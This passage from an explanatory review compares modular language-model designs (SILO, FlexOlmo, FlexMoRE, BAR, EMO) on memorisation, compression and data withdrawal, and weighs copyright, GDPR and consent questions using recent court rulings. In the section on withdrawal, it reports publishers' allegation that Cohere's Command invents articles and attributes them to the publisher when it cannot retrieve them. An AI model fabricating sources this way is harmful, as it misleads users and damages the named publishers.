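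They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document. The model wrote ten continuations of 256 tokens. If any of them was at least 90% similar to the original, the team counted the document as recovered. To check the method, they tried it on a model that they had deliberately trained 100 times on the same data, and recovered 60% of the documents. The other results were much lower:

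- 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on the mathematics set
- 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the mathematics set alone
- 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert

The 0.1% probably comes from openings that allow only one likely continuation, so a model can complete them without having seen the document. FlexOlmo's 0.7%, or about 70 of the 10,000 documents, is clearly above that level.

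Shi and colleagues regard these rates as a likely upper limit because, they write, mathematics was the smallest of the closed sets and its expert went through the data about three times. But their statistics show that the Reddit set was half the size of the mathematics set. Training the Reddit expert on 50 billion tokens would mean about five passes through its data, so it may have memorised more. The 0.7% also applies to someone using the complete model. Someone who holds the weights could run the mathematics expert with only the public one, which the team did not test.

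For private or sensitive data, the FlexOlmo paper recommends training the expert with differential privacy, which limits each record's effect on the weights and adds random noise. This mathematically bounds what the weights can reveal about any single record. Each owner can decide separately whether to use the method. The noise usually makes a model less accurate, and the experiments did not include an expert trained this way, so they do not show how much of FlexOlmo's benefit would remain.

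### Smaller experts: FlexMoRE

Each FlexOlmo expert adds 4.3 billion parameters, so a model with many owners would soon become too large for most computers. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found that most experts can be much smaller. They subtracted the public model's weights from each expert that Ai2 had released, leaving only the changes from the owner's training. They then approximated each table of changes by the product of two much thinner tables. The width of these tables, called the rank, determines the size of the compressed expert.

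The experts needed very different ranks. In the best mixture, the news expert had rank 1, which made it 99.96% smaller, while the mathematics expert had rank 2,048, which made it 31% smaller. The mixture averaged 47.18 on six groups of benchmarks with 10.75 billion parameters, compared with 45.46 and 33.27 billion for FlexOlmo with full-sized experts.

These six groups left out the dedicated tests of mathematics, code and poetry, where the experts had helped most. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the public model alone averaged 47.5 on the same six groups, and the full FlexOlmo averaged 52.2. The two teams' scores may not be strictly comparable, partly because Ai2 did not release the educational-text expert. Still, FlexMoRE's result is better evidence that compression preserves the experts' performance than that the experts improve on the public model.

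Pirchert and colleagues also found that using more experts per token can lower performance. FlexOlmo's average score fell from 45.46 with four active experts to 41.30 with all seven. Shi and colleagues had reported that performance on MMLU levelled off after four.

Compression leaves an owner's ability to withdraw intact, because each compressed expert depends only on the public model and one owner's data.

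### Shared layers that change: BAR

The models described so far had mostly learned to predict text. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse harmful requests. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to build experts for post-training and found that FlexOlmo's frozen layers hindered training. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool training. Tool use involves new special tokens, so unfreezing the layers that convert tokens into vectors and back raised the score to 46.4.

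Their method, BAR, therefore lets each expert change some of the shared layers. Experts that go through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, can change all of them. The developer then averages the different versions of the shared layers and trains the router on a sample of data from every domain. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, BAR averaged 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. The team also replaced the code expert with a better one, which raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and left the other scores almost unchanged.

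Deleting a BAR expert leaves some influence of its data in the router and in the shared layers, which are averaged across all experts. If the developer had kept each expert's version of the shared layers, it could recompute the average without the deleted expert's version, which takes only arithmetic. It would then have to retrain the router without that owner's examples. Morrison and colleagues do not test this. They designed BAR for developers who want to update their own models. Training BAR's router also requires pooling a sample of everyone's data, which FlexOlmo avoids.

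### Topics instead of owners: EMO

In *EMO* (2026), Wang, Bhagia and Min gave up fixed domains. They argue that dividing the data in advance requires labels that can be ambiguous, and limits what the model can learn. EMO has 128 small experts in each layer, which all train together on pooled text. For each document, the router picks a group of experts, and every token in the document can use only those experts. Over a trillion tokens of training, groups came to specialise in topics such as health, US politics and film reviews.

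An operator can keep only the experts that matter for a task. Keeping a quarter of them reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with more than 10 for an ordinary mixture of experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators might one day switch off groups of experts linked to gambling or adult content in products for children, but they have not tested this.

EMO's experts no longer correspond to owners. Articles from two newspapers would probably train many of the same experts, and one newspaper's articles on health and politics would train different ones. Removing a group of experts might make the model worse at a topic, but it would not withdraw any one owner's text, so FlexOlmo is still the better fit for owners who want to leave.

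### Adoption

Shi has said that the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of US cancer centres, applies the FlexOlmo framework. The framework suits cancer centres because they hold valuable records that they cannot easily pool. But the FlexOlmo paper does not mention the alliance, and its experiments included no patient records. The experiments therefore don't show how well an expert trained on such records would perform, especially with differential privacy, which Shi and colleagues recommend for this kind of data.

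## Do these designs settle the questions of copyright and consent?

Neither paper claims to settle the questions of copyright and consent. Min and colleagues say they do not aim to take a side in the legal debate, and Shi and colleagues call the law and ethics of training data "evolving and uncertain". But SILO is based on the assumption that looking up protected text is legally safer than training on it, and both designs are based on the assumption that owners will value being able to withdraw their data. Court rulings and official reports since 2023 bear on the first assumption, and the second depends on what withdrawal achieves.

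### What the papers claim

SILO's legal argument concerns fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without a licence. Min and colleagues cite claims that generative models do not qualify because they may output protected text verbatim, while classifiers, which only sort text, are more likely to qualify. They concede that a datastore still serves a generative model, but argue that a fair-use defence is more likely to succeed if the developer can show which text supported each prediction and can remove text on request. They also argue that a datastore suits the GDPR, because an operator can find, correct or erase a person's data in it.

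According to the SILO paper, the design does not remove all legal risk. The operator still needs permission for copyrighted text in the datastore wherever crediting the source is not enough, and must add its own safeguards against verbatim copying.

FlexOlmo's claims have less to do with fair use, because it depends on owners taking part. Shi and colleagues write that some organisations, such as hospitals bound by the US health privacy law HIPAA, cannot share data at all, while others can share it only under certain conditions. A licence may forbid commercial use or expire on a set date, and a company may open its internal code only to certain engineers. With FlexOlmo, an operator could include an expert when serving university researchers and leave it out for paying customers. With a conventional model, the operator would have to train two versions.

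### Is lookup legally safer than training?

US courts weigh four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used, and the effect on the work's market. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes neither attribution nor an offer to remove the work later.

The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), came close to reversing SILO's ranking of the legal risks of training and retrieval. In its view, training a general model on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative", meaning that the use serves a different purpose from the original works. For example, a model trained partly on novels can correct grammar or translate emails. Retrieval selects individual works for their relevance to a user's request. The Office considers it less likely to be transformative when the system summarises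 or abridges those works instead of linking to them.

The Copyright Office, whose views do not bind courts, also distinguishes the copies made in training from those made in retrieval. Assembling a training set and training on it both involve copying, but the finished weights infringe only if the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression. A retrieval system copies works when the developer fills the database and again when the system passes a passage to the model.

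Its description of retrieval fits SILO's retrieval-in-context method better than kNN-LM, which never adds a retrieved passage to the model's input. A court might therefore find kNN-LM less like an abridgement. But a kNN-LM datastore still records every token of every work, and kNN-LM helped most with near-repetitions, where copying is also most likely. These are inferences from the method, and a court could disagree.

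Two federal judges in California also ruled for developers on training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he warned that other developers could lose if plaintiffs brought better evidence. The *Bartz* distinction could be a problem for SILO because a datastore is a library that the operator keeps. The datastore in the Harry Potter test came from Books3, a collection of pirated books.

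Rights holders dispute both rulings. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity argues in a court brief that the judges misapplied *Warhol*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. The coalition reads *Warhol* as weighing strongly against commercial uses that serve substantially the same purpose as the original.

It filed that brief in a case that the developer later lost. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for court opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, revised his own earlier decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use. The Third Circuit upheld that ruling on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can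 be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that Ross had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose" and aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters.

*Ross* supports SILO's caution about weights. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) points out in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Ross's tool gave users court opinions, which have no copyright, and did not reproduce the headnotes. He was therefore puzzled that the trial court did not consider the use transformative. Evidently, a developer can lose over training even when its product outputs none of the protected text. But the appeal court reasoned that Ross competed with the source for a similar purpose, and that reasoning would apply equally to a news service that looks up a newspaper's archive. The judges also stressed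 that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect pending suits to test its reach soon.

Companies have also been sued over retrieval products. In February 2025 fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast and the *Los Angeles Times*, sued Cohere, a Canadian company whose Command models can fetch articles while answering a question. Cohere asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, including the claim that Command's "substitutive summaries" infringe copyright. Judge Colleen McMahon (2025) refused in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*. The publishers had submitted 75 examples of Command's output. In one, a request about undecided voters allegedly produced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article, almost unchanged.

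At that stage the judge had to assume that the publishers' account was true. The decision on summaries also considered only whether they resembled the articles closely enough, so it leaves fair use open. McMahon confirmed that Cohere may republish the facts in an article, as opposed to the way the article expresses them. In a similar suit from October 2024, which the Copyright Office cites, Dow Jones accuses the AI search company Perplexity of copying its articles into a retrieval index.

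The Cohere case also shows that attribution can create problems. Command's "Under the Hood" feature lets users open the full text of the documents behind an answer. The publishers say it displays even their paywalled articles, and they count this as part of the infringement. SILO's operator could also display the source text behind an answer. Given the Copyright Office's distinction between summaries and links, showing a title and a link would probably be safer than showing the retrieved passage.

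The ability to remove text could hurt an operator that doesn't use it. Under the standard that McMahon applied, a company can be liable for its users' infringement if it knew or had reason to know of it. The publishers point out that Cohere kept copying after they sent it a letter demanding that it stop. An operator with a searchable datastore could hardly claim ignorance after such a letter, because it can easily check whether it holds a publisher's articles.

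These sources do not support SILO's ordering as a general rule. The Copyright Office and the two California rulings favour training over retrieval or at least accept some training, but *Ross* shows that training can still infringe, and the Cohere ruling leaves the legality of retrieval undecided. SILO's stronger advantage is that its operator can delete a text on the day a licence runs out or a court rules against the operator. A developer that trained a model on the same text would have to retrain it or rely on unlearning, which usually left traces in the MUSE tests.

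### European rules

EU law lets copyright owners object before anyone copies their work. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved that right, for example in a machine-readable notice on a website. Offering to delete the text later does not excuse ignoring the notice. The directive also lets miners keep their copies only as long as the mining requires, which is hard to reconcile with a datastore meant to run for years.

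The GDPR's right to erasure has conditions and exceptions, but where it applies, SILO makes it easy to honour for text in the datastore. The public domain text used to train SILO's weights can also contain personal data, since much of it consists of court decisions, which name the people involved. If one of them won the right to erasure, the developer would have the same difficulty removing text from the weights as with other language models. Min and colleagues also list duties that later deletion cannot meet, such as obtaining consent before processing someone's data.

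### Separate permissions and payment

Min and colleagues suggest that owners could give separate permissions for training and for lookup. They expect some owners to be more willing to allow lookup than training, because those owners could withdraw their text later and receive credit for each prediction it supported.

News publishers may prefer the opposite. The Copyright Office reports that they are particularly concerned about retrieval. A model that looks up today's articles can give readers a reason not to visit the newspaper's site, whereas one trained on last year's articles cannot report today's news. A novelist might worry less about lookup than about a model that learns to write similar novels. Separate permissions would let each choose, but lookup would not always be the cheaper licence.

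SILO also raises the possibility of paying owners whenever their text contributes to a prediction. It gives no formula, but one could be based on the probabilities in kNN-LM. In the earlier example, the model gave "green" a final probability of 0.43 after the words "a jet of". The two entries from the novel contributed 0.38 of that, and the weights contributed the other 0.05. A rule that paid in proportion to these contributions would credit the novel with 88% of that token.

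Such a rule would be easy to calculate but might not reward the right things. The novel's owner would earn as much when the novel helped predict "the" as when it helped predict a distinctive phrase, unless the formula corrected for words the model could have predicted alone. Owners could also collect more by filling the datastore with text that resembles common requests. With retrieval in context, the operator can see that the model received a passage but not how much the passage affected the output. A high router weight in FlexOlmo doesn't show that an expert improved the answer, either.

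A working payment system could weaken the fair-use defence that SILO is meant to strengthen. Courts consider harm to the market for a work, and the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argues that this includes an established market for licensing training data. By the same reasoning, once operators can easily buy permission for lookup, those who do not pay will find it harder to argue that their use is fair.

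### One document or one module

The two designs let owners withdraw different things:

| | SILO | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit an owner can withdraw | One document | One expert |
| How to remove a single article | Delete its datastore entries | Retrain the expert without it |
| Who must hold the text | The operator | Only the owner |
| Who carries out the withdrawal | The operator | The operator |

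It is therefore hard to remove small amounts of data from FlexOlmo. If one patient asked a hospital to erase a record, the hospital would have to retrain or withdraw its entire expert.

FlexOlmo also suits large owners better than individual authors. The smallest data set in its experiments had 10 billion tokens, about as much text as 75,000 novels. A novelist would have to join with many others, perhaps through a publisher or an authors' society, and the group would then own the expert. If one member wanted to leave, the group would have to retrain the expert. In SILO, a novelist could withdraw one book without affecting anyone else.

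### What withdrawal leaves behind

Shi and colleagues guarantee that owners can remove their own data, but not copies of it in someone else's data, such as newspaper articles that other websites have republished. A newspaper would therefore have to check the public training data for copies of its articles before joining, which it could do only if the developer let it search that data.

If developers tune the router or use BAR's shared layers, those components can also retain some of a departing owner's influence. This is an inference from how the designs work, as are the limits below, which would apply even if an operator removed every trace of the owner's data from its own copy.

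- **Published weights cannot be recalled.** Anyone can download FlexOlmo's experts, as the FlexMoRE team did. If an owner had contributed one of those experts and later withdrew it, Ai2 could remove it from its own model but could not delete other people's copies. An owner who wants to keep the option of leaving should therefore let the operator run the expert but not publish it. The same applies to a SILO datastore.
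- **The operator controls the switch.** An owner can ask for removal but cannot see whether it has happened. Detection tests such as Min-K% Prob are too unreliable to settle a dispute over one text. Owners would need a contract that gives them a right to inspect the system.
- **Past outputs remain.** The Copyright Office notes that many chat systems keep a history of the conversation, which may include retrieved text. An article could survive there after the operator had deleted it from the datastore. Other developers may also have trained models on outputs that drew on it.

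Withdrawal may also lead a model to make things up. The Cohere publishers allege that when Command cannot look up an article that a user asks for, it often invents one and presents it under the publisher's name. McMahon also allowed their trademark claims over this to proceed. A newspaper that withdrew from SILO or FlexOlmo could face the same problem, unless the operator also trained the model to indicate that the article was unavailable.

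### Opting out and prior consent

An opt-out lets an operator use a text until someone objects. The owner has to discover the use, find the right person to contact and make a request, and the operator may have profited from the text in the meantime. If prior consent is required, the operator has to ask first and can't use the text unless the owner agrees.

A company could fill SILO's datastore only with text it had permission to use, but the software would work the same way if the company copied text first and waited for complaints. Min and colleagues used copyrighted books and private emails to test SILO's performance, and they do not report asking the writers for permission.

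FlexOlmo comes closer to requiring consent. Someone has to train an expert on the text, and if a hospital's records never leave its computers, only the hospital can do so. But the protection comes from the hospital's control of the records. Anyone who has a copy of a text can train an expert on it, as Shi and colleagues did with Reddit posts from an earlier public collection.

Advocates of either design can fairly reply that both let owners choose whether to contribute. A conventional developer can also ask permission first, but the owner's decision is then practically irreversible. Owners who can withdraw their data later may be more willing to agree, and they can agree for a limited period or use.

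The organisation that contributes the data may not be able to consent for everyone concerned. A hospital holds records about patients, a forum holds its users' posts, and a newspaper may have only limited rights to articles by freelance writers. FlexOlmo calls the organisation the "data owner" and lets it decide whether its data is used. The patients, users and writers have a say only through their agreements with that organisation or through the law.

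FlexOlmo's public model is the largest exception to consent. Shi and colleagues treat its training text as free of restrictions, but that text comes from Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages. As McMahon notes in summarising the complaint against Cohere, Common Crawl does not separate copyrighted works from those in the public domain. SILO would have classed most of these pages as high-risk. The people who wrote them contributed no expert that they could withdraw, and the operator cannot switch off the public model because every expert depends on it. A developer could start instead from a model trained on openly licensed text, such as Comma, but every owner would then have to train a new expert to match it.
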